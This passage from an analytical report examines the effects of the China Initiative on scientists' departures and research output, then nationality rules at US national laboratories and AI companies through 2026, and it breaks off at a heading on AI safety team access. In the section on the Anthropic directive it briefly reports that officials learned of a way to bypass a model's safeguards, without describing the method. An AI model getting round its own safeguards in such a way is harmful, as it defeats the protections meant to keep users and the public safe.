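Only 6.8% of the people invited to take the survey gave valid responses. Angry scientists may have been more likely to reply, while some frightened scientists didn't respond because they suspected the survey was an FBI trap. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can say which was stronger. Among non-Chinese scientists, 44% thought academic espionage and intellectual theft by Chinese scientists were a serious problem, compared with 14% of Chinese scientists.

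### Who left

Xie and colleagues also tried to count the scientists who actually left. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a huge database of scientific papers, for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames. They counted a scientist as having left if the person's first paper gave an American address and later papers gave a Chinese address and no American one. They dated each departure to the year of the scientist's first paper after the last one with an American address.

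This method detects a move only when the scientist next publishes, which may be a year or more later. It misses people who changed their surname on marriage and anyone who published a first paper in China before coming to America. It also counts students who had always planned to go home after their doctorate.

Lo reported the best-known result in *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*, which is that 1,415 scientists, or 1,490 including social scientists, moved to Chinese institutions in 2021. Departures had been rising for years before the China Initiative began.

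| Year | Scientists who switched to Chinese affiliations, including social scientists |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 370 |
| 2014 | 691 |
| 2018 | 1,062 |
| 2019 | 1,173 |
| 2020 | 1,215 |
| 2021 | 1,490 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018, but this depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Between 2014 and 2018, yearly departures grew by about 93 people, or about 11%, a year. Continued growth of 93 a year would have produced about 1,340 departures in 2021, about 150 fewer than the real figure, while continued growth of 11% would have produced about 1,466, only 24 fewer. The programme may have added anything from very few departures to a couple of hundred in 2021, and these totals alone are not enough to narrow the range.

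China was also becoming a better place to do science. Its universities had growing budgets and offered returning scientists good pay, high status and capable assistants. These attractions probably explain most of the rise before 2018, and they persisted afterwards.

The pandemic makes the last two years of data harder to interpret. China's strict border controls made moving difficult, which could explain why departures hardly rose in 2020 and then jumped by 275 in 2021. One scientist said in the survey that only the travel restrictions and his American citizenship had kept his family from leaving for good.

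The life sciences provide a better clue, because departures there after 2019 slowed among junior scientists but rose among experienced ones. Experienced scientists were the most likely to hold NIH grants, and the NIH was then running its own investigations of foreign ties. Fear of investigation would explain this pattern better than a general improvement in Chinese science, which should have attracted both groups. But Chinese recruiters were especially keen on established scientists, so the pattern only suggests that fear played a part.

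Far fewer scientists left than arrived. Chinese students on temporary visas earned 5,730 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. In earlier years, about 87% of such graduates had planned to stay. At that rate, the 2020 class alone would add roughly 5,000 scientists to the country. But by the end of 2021, more than half a dozen leading researchers of Chinese descent had moved to China or were looking for posts there, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The China Project's *U.S. drops 'China Initiative' case against MIT professor* (2022).

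Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent returnee, directed a centre for computer vision and machine learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now works at Peking University. When his plans became known, an article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home. The anonymous author had no way to know why Zhu left, and Zhu also had the chance to run a new, well-funded AI institute in Beijing.

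## What the China Initiative did to research output

Far more scientists of Chinese origin stayed in the United States than left, so any large effect on American research probably came through the work of those who stayed. Economists and political scientists have looked for one in the publication records of many thousands of researchers. Their evidence is stronger than the figures for any earlier regime, mainly because they had large comparison groups.

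These studies could not separate the effect of the prosecutions from other pressures, though. US-China relations had been worsening since about 2016, and in 2018 the NIH began its own investigations of foreign ties. The studies therefore measure a combined effect, even when they call it the effect of the China Initiative.

### The NIH investigations

On 20 August 2018, about three months before the Justice Department started the China Initiative, NIH director Francis Collins wrote to American universities calling for investigations of foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, according to *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022). About 90% of the cases concerned resources or activities in China, and the usual complaint was that a scientist had not reported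 foreign support on a federal grant. Criminal investigations were rare, but some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

### How difference-in-differences works

Comparing scientists' output before and after 2018 would not show what the investigations did, because the pandemic and much else changed in the same years. Comparing scientists who work with China with those who don't would also mislead, because the two groups already differed. A method called difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a similar group that the policy did not touch:

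effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose that American scientists with Chinese co-authors published 6.0 papers a year before 2018 and 6.2 afterwards, while similar scientists with co-authors in other countries went from 5.0 to 5.6. Then

effect = (6.2 − 6.0) − (5.6 − 5.0) = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The affected scientists published more than before, and more than the comparison group, but 0.4 fewer papers a year than expected.

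That expectation depends on the "parallel trends" assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. The assumption is more believable if the groups moved together before 2018, which researchers can check, but nobody can observe what would have happened afterwards without the policy. The policy must also not have affected the comparison group. The estimate will be too small if scientists who work with Germans became more cautious too, and too large if they won the grants that others lost.

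With thousands of researchers and several years of data, the subtraction becomes an equation. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, write it as

y_it = β(T_i × Post_t) + γX_i + δ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the output of researcher i in year t. T_i is 1 for the affected group and 0 for the comparison group, and Post_t is 1 from 2018 onwards. X_i stands for fixed characteristics such as field and earlier productivity, δ_t for changes that affected everyone in a given year, and ε_it for everything else. The coefficient β measures the effect.

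### American scientists with Chinese collaborators

Jia and colleagues studied more than 102,000 American life scientists who led research projects and had foreign co-authors. The affected group was the 32,056 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The other 70,746 had worked with people in other countries but with nobody in China up to 2018. The table gives the average number of citations to the papers a scientist published in a year.

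| | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2020 | Later figure as a share of earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese collaborators | 338.5 | 135.5 | 40.0% |
| Other foreign collaborators only | 106.6 | 45.6 | 42.8% |

Both groups' figures fell steeply because newer papers had had less time to collect citations. Comparing proportions is fairer than simple subtraction, which would exaggerate the effect because the first group started with three times as many citations. The first group's share is about 6% lower than the second's (40.0 ÷ 42.8 ≈ 0.94). After adjusting for differences between individuals, Jia and colleagues estimated a 7.2% loss of citations. The number of biomedical papers fell by only 1.9%, or roughly one paper per scientist every eight years.

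ABC 17 News reported that a later version of the study put the loss of citations at 10%. Because the study included so many scientists, the choice of years and comparison group probably adds more uncertainty than sampling error does.

Even if all 214 investigated scientists belonged to the affected group, they made up less than 1% of it. If they had all stopped working, the group's average would have fallen by less than 1%, unless they were unusually prominent. So if political tensions caused the 7% loss, most of it must have come from people whom the NIH never investigated. This is some of the best evidence of a chilling effect in American science. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they were less willing to start projects with Chinese partners and had lost time by switching to other topics. Others had lost NIH money or access to Chinese students.

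The losses were also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on collaboration with China, as one would expect if the tensions caused them. The main reason to doubt the result is that the groups were so different. The affected scientists published almost twice as many papers, and highly productive people may react differently to a shock such as the pandemic. Jia and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups more alike and found no clear difference in their trends before the investigations.

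### Students and scientists of Chinese origin

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) defined the affected group by ethnicity, which they inferred from names. They took career data from CVs that researchers post on ORCID, a website for academics, so they could follow students who had not yet published.

Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. Those who did come were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The first version of the paper put the fall in entry at 16%, which is the figure in Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds*. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, gives 3.7%, which is probably the same fall in percentage points and would mean that the share choosing an American programme dropped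 from roughly 24% to 20%.

Chinese universities were improving in these years, which would have attracted Chinese students more than others, violating the parallel-trends assumption. But the students also became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, which better universities in China can't explain. The results also held for ethnically Chinese students who were not from China. Both findings suggest that the students were avoiding the United States in particular. Much of this shift happened before the China Initiative began, so the prosecutions can have caused only part of it.

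Flynn and colleagues also measured how much Chinese and American scientists cited each other's work, with British papers as the comparison. The share of references in Chinese papers that went to American research fell by 4–7% after 2016, and the share that went to recently published American research fell by 10–12%. American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before.

The estimates for ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States are less stable. In the October 2024 version of Flynn and colleagues' paper, these scientists published 2–6% less than matched colleagues, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%. In the current version, the figures are 8–11% and 10%. The two productivity ranges do not overlap, so choices about data or method must matter more than either range indicates. Hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic also complicates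 the estimates, because it hurt ethnically Chinese scientists far more than the comparison group.

### Researchers in China

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the Chinese side of the broken collaborations. Using Scopus, a database of 78 million publications, they found 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. They compared this group with 17,858 researchers who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. Both groups benefited from China's growing research budgets because they worked there.

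After 2018 the first group lost an average of 3.86 citations a year relative to the second, with a standard error of 0.77, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 5.4. The average before 2018 was 63.6, so the loss was about 6% (roughly 4% to 8%). The number of papers in the most-cited 5% of journals fell by about 9%, but the total number of papers fell by only about 2%.

The affected researchers found as many new co-authors as before, but the replacements had weaker citation records. Researchers whose American partners had usually been the last-named author, who in most laboratory sciences heads the project, lost 7.1 citations a year and 23% of their top-journal papers. Those whose American partners had usually been in the middle of the author list had no measurable losses.

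Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant fall in the output of researchers in China who had relied on American science. The two results are compatible because Flynn and colleagues defined reliance by which papers a researcher cited, while Aghion and colleagues studied people who had lost research partners. Flynn and colleagues also counted papers, whereas most of the damage Aghion and colleagues found was to citations and top-journal papers.

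The citation estimate has a serious weakness, because the two groups' citations appear to have been moving differently before 2018. If they had been moving in parallel, differences as large as those observed would have occurred by chance only about six times in a thousand. The data on top-journal papers passed the same test easily, so the 9% loss is the safer result. Aghion and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the shock had come in 2010 and found no break in the trend that year, which is reassuring.

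An earlier study by Li and Wang found a much smaller effect on Chinese researchers. Aghion and colleagues argue that the study was biased because it matched people by their output just before 2018. This tends to select comparison researchers who were having unusually good years. Their output later fell back to normal, which hid some of the affected group's losses.

### Why 13% became 6%

The widely reported 13% drop in Chinese researchers' citations comes from the 2023 draft, which compared the drop with the median researcher's citations instead of the average.

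| Draft | Citations lost per year | Level before the shock | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 5.27 | Median of 39 | About 13% |
| July 2023 | 5.27 | Mean of 98.8 | About 5% |
| October 2025 | 3.86 | Mean of 63.6 | About 6% |

The estimated loss is better compared with the mean number of citations than with the median, because the loss is also an average and the most-cited third of researchers lost by far the most. The mean is far above the median because a few researchers collect enormous numbers of citations, and the loss was never close to 13% of the mean. The mean fell between drafts, probably because the later draft also counted years in which a researcher published nothing.

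The November 2024 draft, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024), already gave the newer estimate of about 6% in its results, but its abstract still said 13%. The October 2025 version corrected the abstract, so the lower figure there did not reflect new evidence.

The group's estimate of China's total losses is much less reliable, and the latest figure, 20%, should carry little weight. In 2024 they calculated that the shock had reduced China's output of top-journal papers by around 6%, and in 2025 they raised this to 20%. The estimated effect on each researcher had not changed. The figure rose because they had increased their estimate of the overall drop in American collaboration from 1.5% of China's top-journal output to 5%, and both calculations multiply that drop by about four. In both, the group also assumes that researchers outside the study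 lost as much from each broken collaboration as those in it.

### Grants and changes of topic

In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the funding of 6,926 American scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese co-authors with that of 13,685 matched scientists who had worked only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. The reported p-value of 0.001 implies a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The first group's funding from all sources fell by about 11%, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

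By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese collaborators had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The two groups had shown no such difference before 2019. Some of those who stopped may have moved to companies, where scientists often publish less.

Many of those who stayed changed topic, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues measured these changes by comparing the journals a scientist cited with those cited in their earlier work. Scientists who switched lost less funding on average, but in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics, those who switched lost more. Switching also gave no measurable protection to scientists of Asian descent or to those early in their careers. Because scientists chose whether to switch, those who did well may simply have had more options.

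The figures don't show whether scientists applied for fewer grants or won fewer of those they applied for. Surveys suggest that some stopped applying. Evidence also suggests that a Chinese partner makes a proposal harder to fund. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from Stanford's centre on China's economy, describes an experiment in which 68% of policymakers unconditionally supported a proposal with a German partner, but only 28% supported an otherwise identical one with a Chinese partner. Scientists seldom rejected either proposal outright, but they rejected the one with a Chinese partner more often (4.5%) than the one with a German partner (1.9%).

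### Citations and quality

Citations measure attention, which depends partly on who is reading. American scientists with Chinese collaborators probably have more readers in China than their colleagues do. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists were citing American research less, so some of the 7% loss in the NIH study could reflect knowledge travelling less freely rather than a decline in the quality of American science.

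Aghion and colleagues tested for a similar problem by grouping citations by origin. Citations to the affected Chinese researchers fell in the United States, China and most of the rest of the world, but not in Europe, so a loss of American readers can't be the whole explanation. Because older papers have had longer to collect citations, Aghion and colleagues also counted only those a paper received within five or ten years, and the decline in citations shrank to about 4%.

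Neither measure captures projects that scientists never started. Jia and colleagues therefore expect the damage to grow over time, since a collaboration that would have begun in 2019 might not have produced its best paper until years later.

### Whether the work moved or disappeared

A difference-in-differences estimate measures how far one group fell behind another, and that gap is not always a loss to science as a whole. Congress sets the federal research budget, so a grant that one scientist loses often goes to someone else. Much of the 17.5% gap in funding is probably such a transfer. If some of the money went to the comparison group, the gap overstates what the affected scientists lost. Students who chose Canada or Britain still became scientists. Aghion and colleagues suggest that Europe may have gained the most from the broken partnerships.

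The United States and China both seem to have lost some research output. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that in the fields the NIH investigations damaged most, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world. Other countries could have taken over part of that work, so the comparison doesn't show how much research the world lost.

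The studies also don't fully agree about American losses. Aghion and colleagues write in their conclusion that American researchers with Chinese collaborators "do not appear to be affected", but elsewhere in the paper they cite the NIH study as evidence that both countries suffered. The NIH study covers only life scientists, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### The pandemic

Difference-in-differences removes any effect of the pandemic that was the same for both groups. But the pandemic probably harmed collaboration with China more than collaboration with most other countries, because China kept its borders closed for so long. This would make the investigations look more damaging than they were. Research on the virus may have had the opposite effect by encouraging American and Chinese life scientists to work together.

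The pandemic is least likely to have distorted the estimate for doctoral students, since the data end in 2019. It could have affected the NIH study more, because 2020 makes up half of that study's later period. In the study of researchers in China, both groups faced the same restrictions, and Aghion and colleagues see no reason for the pandemic to have hurt one more than the other. Collaboration between the United States and China had also begun to weaken before the pandemic. The American share of co-authors on Chinese papers started falling in 2018, while the European share kept rising.

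That timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to the China Initiative alone. The programme began in November 2018, and a paper typically spends several months in review, so very little of the 2018 decline can have been a response to it.

### The value of theft prevented

None of these studies estimates what the investigations protected. They use databases of published papers, which anyone can read, while the benefits of preventing theft would appear in company profits or military advantage. Measuring those benefits with the same method would require a count of thefts from both groups, which nobody has.

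The security concern about universities had some basis. A 2021 study by Stoff and Tiffert, cited by Jia and colleagues, found American institutions collaborating with Chinese institutions that had military ties. Some of those Chinese institutions were under American trade restrictions or involved in mass surveillance. Ending such a collaboration would count as a loss in all of these studies, even if it was the right decision.

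In 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers were collaborating with Americans, compared with 99,000 Americans collaborating with Chinese researchers, so China had more to lose. Someone who sees Chinese science mainly as a threat could count the damage in China as a success, but weakening collaboration may also have harmed American security. In the 2023 draft, Aghion and colleagues found that the affected Chinese researchers became more likely to publish on topics that the American military funds heavily. They suggest that the Chinese government may have redirected these scientists towards subjects of military interest.

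The petroleum company case shows that one large theft can cost more than a great many papers are worth. But that theft was from a company, and the measured losses in research output came largely from pressure on university scientists, few of whom the government ever accused of stealing anything. The investigations could justify those losses only if they prevented valuable thefts from universities or deterred academics from helping with thefts elsewhere. There is little public evidence that they did either on a large scale, though successful deterrence would leave little evidence.

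## Nationality rules at national laboratories and AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The China Initiative mainly affected university scientists, who publish most of their findings. Since 2024 the dispute over foreign researchers has moved towards AI, where companies keep their most valuable work secret and a single theft can matter much more. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files, many about the computer systems that train Google's AI models, while secretly working with technology companies in China.

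### Foreign researchers in American AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes citizens and green-card holders, who are not covered by rules about foreign persons. If they made up half of the 70%, for example, such a rule would apply to only about 35% of leading researchers. Nobody has published their actual share, but AI companies could probably work out their own figures quickly, since employers must record every new hire's citizenship or immigration status on a federal form.

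The rules are strictest for Chinese researchers. Some exceptions in the EAR let companies share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Just Security cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions.

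### Chinese citizens at the national laboratories

In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Energy Secretary granted a waiver. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wanted to go further, and in March 2025 they introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill in June 2026, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), a release from Lee's office.

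In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee and nine other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to exclude Chinese nationals from all 17 national laboratories, most of which do mainly unclassified research. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump had launched two months earlier to use the laboratories for AI. Their letter, released by Cotton's office in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), calls the programme "a modern-day Manhattan Project", although the original project employed Enrico Fermi while he was legally an enemy alien.

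The senators argued that vetting was not enough. They wrote that more Chinese researchers were arriving than the department's counterintelligence office could check, and that China hides people's links to the Communist Party. They added that China can force even scientists with no such links to hand over what they have learned. The department could answer the complaint about numbers by hiring more investigators. The argument about coercion is stronger, because no background check can reveal pressure that China has not yet applied. But China can also put pressure on an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai, and a ban on Chinese nationals would not cover that person.

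Neither this letter nor a second one in June describes a specific theft by a Chinese citizen at a laboratory. Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee, whose cases shaped the scare of 1999, were both American citizens. The security firm Strider reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos later returned to China, some of them to work on military technology. Most of what they took home was presumably expertise from open research. A ban would have kept some of that expertise from reaching China, but Los Alamos would also have lost the scientists' work.

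According to the second letter, from Senator Mike Lee's office (2026), Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories in fiscal year 2025 and had about 1,300 long-term research assignments there. The laboratories also employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals. If no employees also held research assignments, a ban would remove roughly 3,400 researchers and staff. The letter does not include the number who worked on AI or on anything sensitive, and the senators asked the department for some of this information.

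It is unclear whether the ban would cover green-card holders. The January letter says that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval for access in fiscal year 2024, and objects that this total excludes green-card holders. The Washington Times (2026) interpreted the senators as seeking to expel resident aliens too, which would go well beyond export law.

### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the frontier AI company Anthropic a letter restricting two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Just Security, Anthropic would need a licence to send either model to any other country or to release it to any foreign person, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff.

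Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all customers that day. Nationality checks alone would not have been enough, because the licence requirement also covered every foreign destination, and so would have applied to an American customer travelling in France. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and said the officials had described the evidence only verbally.

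Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that competitors' models could do the same things without a bypass. It argued that if every company had to withdraw models for such flaws, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders could not judge the government's evidence because it was not public.

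A nationality rule was also a poor fit for the problem Anthropic described. Anyone who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can exploit it, including American criminals. Foreign intelligence services may be the most dangerous users, but they can also operate through American accounts. Export controls did have the advantage that officials could act within hours.

The letter may have made the weakness harder to repair. Anthropic cut off its foreign staff as well as its customers, so any foreign engineer who worked on Fable 5's safeguards lost access to the model just when the government was worried about those safeguards. The company has not said how many employees this affected.

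On 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access. The settlement covered only these two models, so other companies learned little about when they might receive a similar letter. Administration officials had already considered barring foreign employees from frontier models across the industry. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that companies' objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

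### Legal questions about the directive

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), by Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented". Restricting a widely used AI service for every foreign person in the world was new, but the Commerce Department had used the same method before. It can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a rule, and did so in 2022 to limit Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

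It is unclear whether using such a service counts as receiving an export. Customers send requests to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, but not a copy of the model. The department had previously advised that customers who only use software over the internet do not receive an export of it. The case for treating an individual answer as an export is clearer, because the answer might contain controlled technology, but the June letter restricted all access, even if the answers were harmless.

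The letter's exact wording also mattered to Anthropic's employees. Just Security describes a control on "foreign persons", while Anthropic's statement refers to any "foreign national". Only the second term includes green-card holders. If the letter used "foreign persons", Anthropic did not need to cut off its permanent residents and might have broken the law by doing so. Federal law bars employers from discriminating against many permanent residents because of their citizenship status unless another legal rule requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

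In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A company that cannot predict the next letter may decide it is safer to give foreign staff less access than the law allows, as some satellite companies did.

### The arrest at OpenAI

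On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September, two days after someone installed it. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with the government in the room.

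Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

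Senior officials described the case as a national security matter from the start. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he was about to fly there on a one-way ticket. His lawyers answered that 96 of his 138 airline bookings since January 2021 had been one-way. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors suggested he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

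The court first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk. In November prosecutors said he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). His lawyers said the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

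On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan had spent about six and a half weeks in jail, far less time than Wen Ho Lee did. No court has yet decided whether Alfozan is guilty.

Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to court documents described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). Most nationality rules that officials used or proposed in these years would therefore not have affected his job.

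| Rule | Would it restrict a Saudi citizen with a green card? |
|---|---|
| Security clearance | Yes, but only for classified work |
| Deemed-export rules under the EAR and ITAR | No, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person |
| June 2026 directive to Anthropic, if applied to OpenAI | No if it covered "foreign persons"; yes if it covered "foreign nationals" |
| Senators' proposal for the national laboratories | No, because it concerns Chinese nationals |
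| OpenAI's limits on who could attend executive meetings | Yes, as they would any engineer without permission |

A citizens-only rule at OpenAI would have kept out Alfozan, along with every other permanent resident and foreign employee, but it would not stop an American from doing the same thing. If the allegations are true, the most useful protection was ordinary building security, which found the recorder within about two days.

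### How companies look for spies

AI companies were already strengthening this kind of protection. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-threat investigator and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had also tightened staff vetting and introduced a form of compartmentalization called "information tenting", under which employees could discuss a sensitive project only with others admitted to it. Some staff reportedly found that this made their work harder at first.

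Unlike a nationality rule, these measures can catch a citizen, and they let a company keep its foreign researchers. The harm they do depends on how a company applies them. If investigators concentrate on employees from particular countries, they could cause the fear that Asian American staff at the weapons laboratories described after 1999. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors have published enough about their investigations for outsiders to tell whether this is happening.

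### Cryptography in 1981

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, went through a similar dispute in the 1970s. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, and university researchers had begun publishing codes that it might not be able to break. In 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting such work to foreigners could violate ITAR. The next year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, then withdrew the order after protests.

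The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, looked for a compromise. In February 1981, a group of academics and NSA representatives convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send the agency their papers before publication and could refuse its requests to change or withhold material. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary and harmful.

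The 1981 agreement dealt only with publication. Anyone could still do the research, whatever their nationality, and open cryptography grew quickly during the 1980s. But companies that depended on government business could find it hard to refuse a request not to publish. In 1989 Xerox, a large federal contractor, agreed not to publish a paper on two ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A reviewer leaked the paper, and it soon appeared on the internet.

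A 1987 secrecy order also affected foreign scientists. Three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute had applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. The order barred them from discussing their invention, although they had already presented it at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order.

### The NSA's proposals in December 2026

By 2026 AI models could find cryptographic weaknesses that human experts had missed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The flaws did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

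The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. The agency might require AI company staff to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the report. It also wanted to see important code-breaking results first and to limit what commercial users could do. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

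| | 1981 agreement | Proposals reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Researchers publishing on cryptography | Staff and customers of AI companies |
| What the NSA sees | Papers before publication | Significant code-breaking results, before others do |
| Can researchers refuse? | Yes | Unclear |
| Who may do the research? | Anyone | Only people with clearances, for sensitive work |

Only citizens can normally hold a clearance, so the clearance requirement would add a nationality test that the 1981 agreement did not have. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

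Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The New York Times had earlier reported that the NSA requested the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

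The joint statement neither announces nor denies a pause. It calls testing models' cryptographic abilities the best practice and warns that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. The companies probably paused some work, since several news organisations reported it and none of the three companies publicly denied it. The pause can't have covered everything, because Anthropic published four papers on post-quantum cryptography at the end of November. It may have applied only to attacks on codes now in use, or the papers may have been finished before it began.

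The case for temporary secrecy is fairly strong. Criminals could exploit a published attack at once, while replacing a widely used code takes months or years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own codes in the first half of 2027. Secrecy would have to last until then, about one to seven months from early December, to protect even these two companies. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses before the replacements are ready.

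Cryptographic secrets have sometimes lasted much longer. IBM discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s, but Americans rediscovered it within a few years. AI will probably make such discoveries spread faster. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

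A particular attack can be kept secret without excluding foreign researchers from the whole subject. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001 and the NSA later approved for Top Secret information. A mostly European team designed the basis of ML-KEM, one of the new post-quantum standards. A clearance rule would not stop such people from working in universities or abroad, but it would make it much harder for American AI companies to get their help finding flaws.

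## What the record implies for staffing AI safety teams

A clearance rule for cryptography would affect AI companies' safety teams, because part of their job is finding out whether a model can break codes. Safety teams study what a model can do, whether it behaves as its developers intended, and what went wrong when it didn't, so they need much of the same access as the people who build it. Keeping a safety researcher away from a dangerous model can therefore create a risk, because that researcher might have found the danger.

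### Which safety work needs sensitive access

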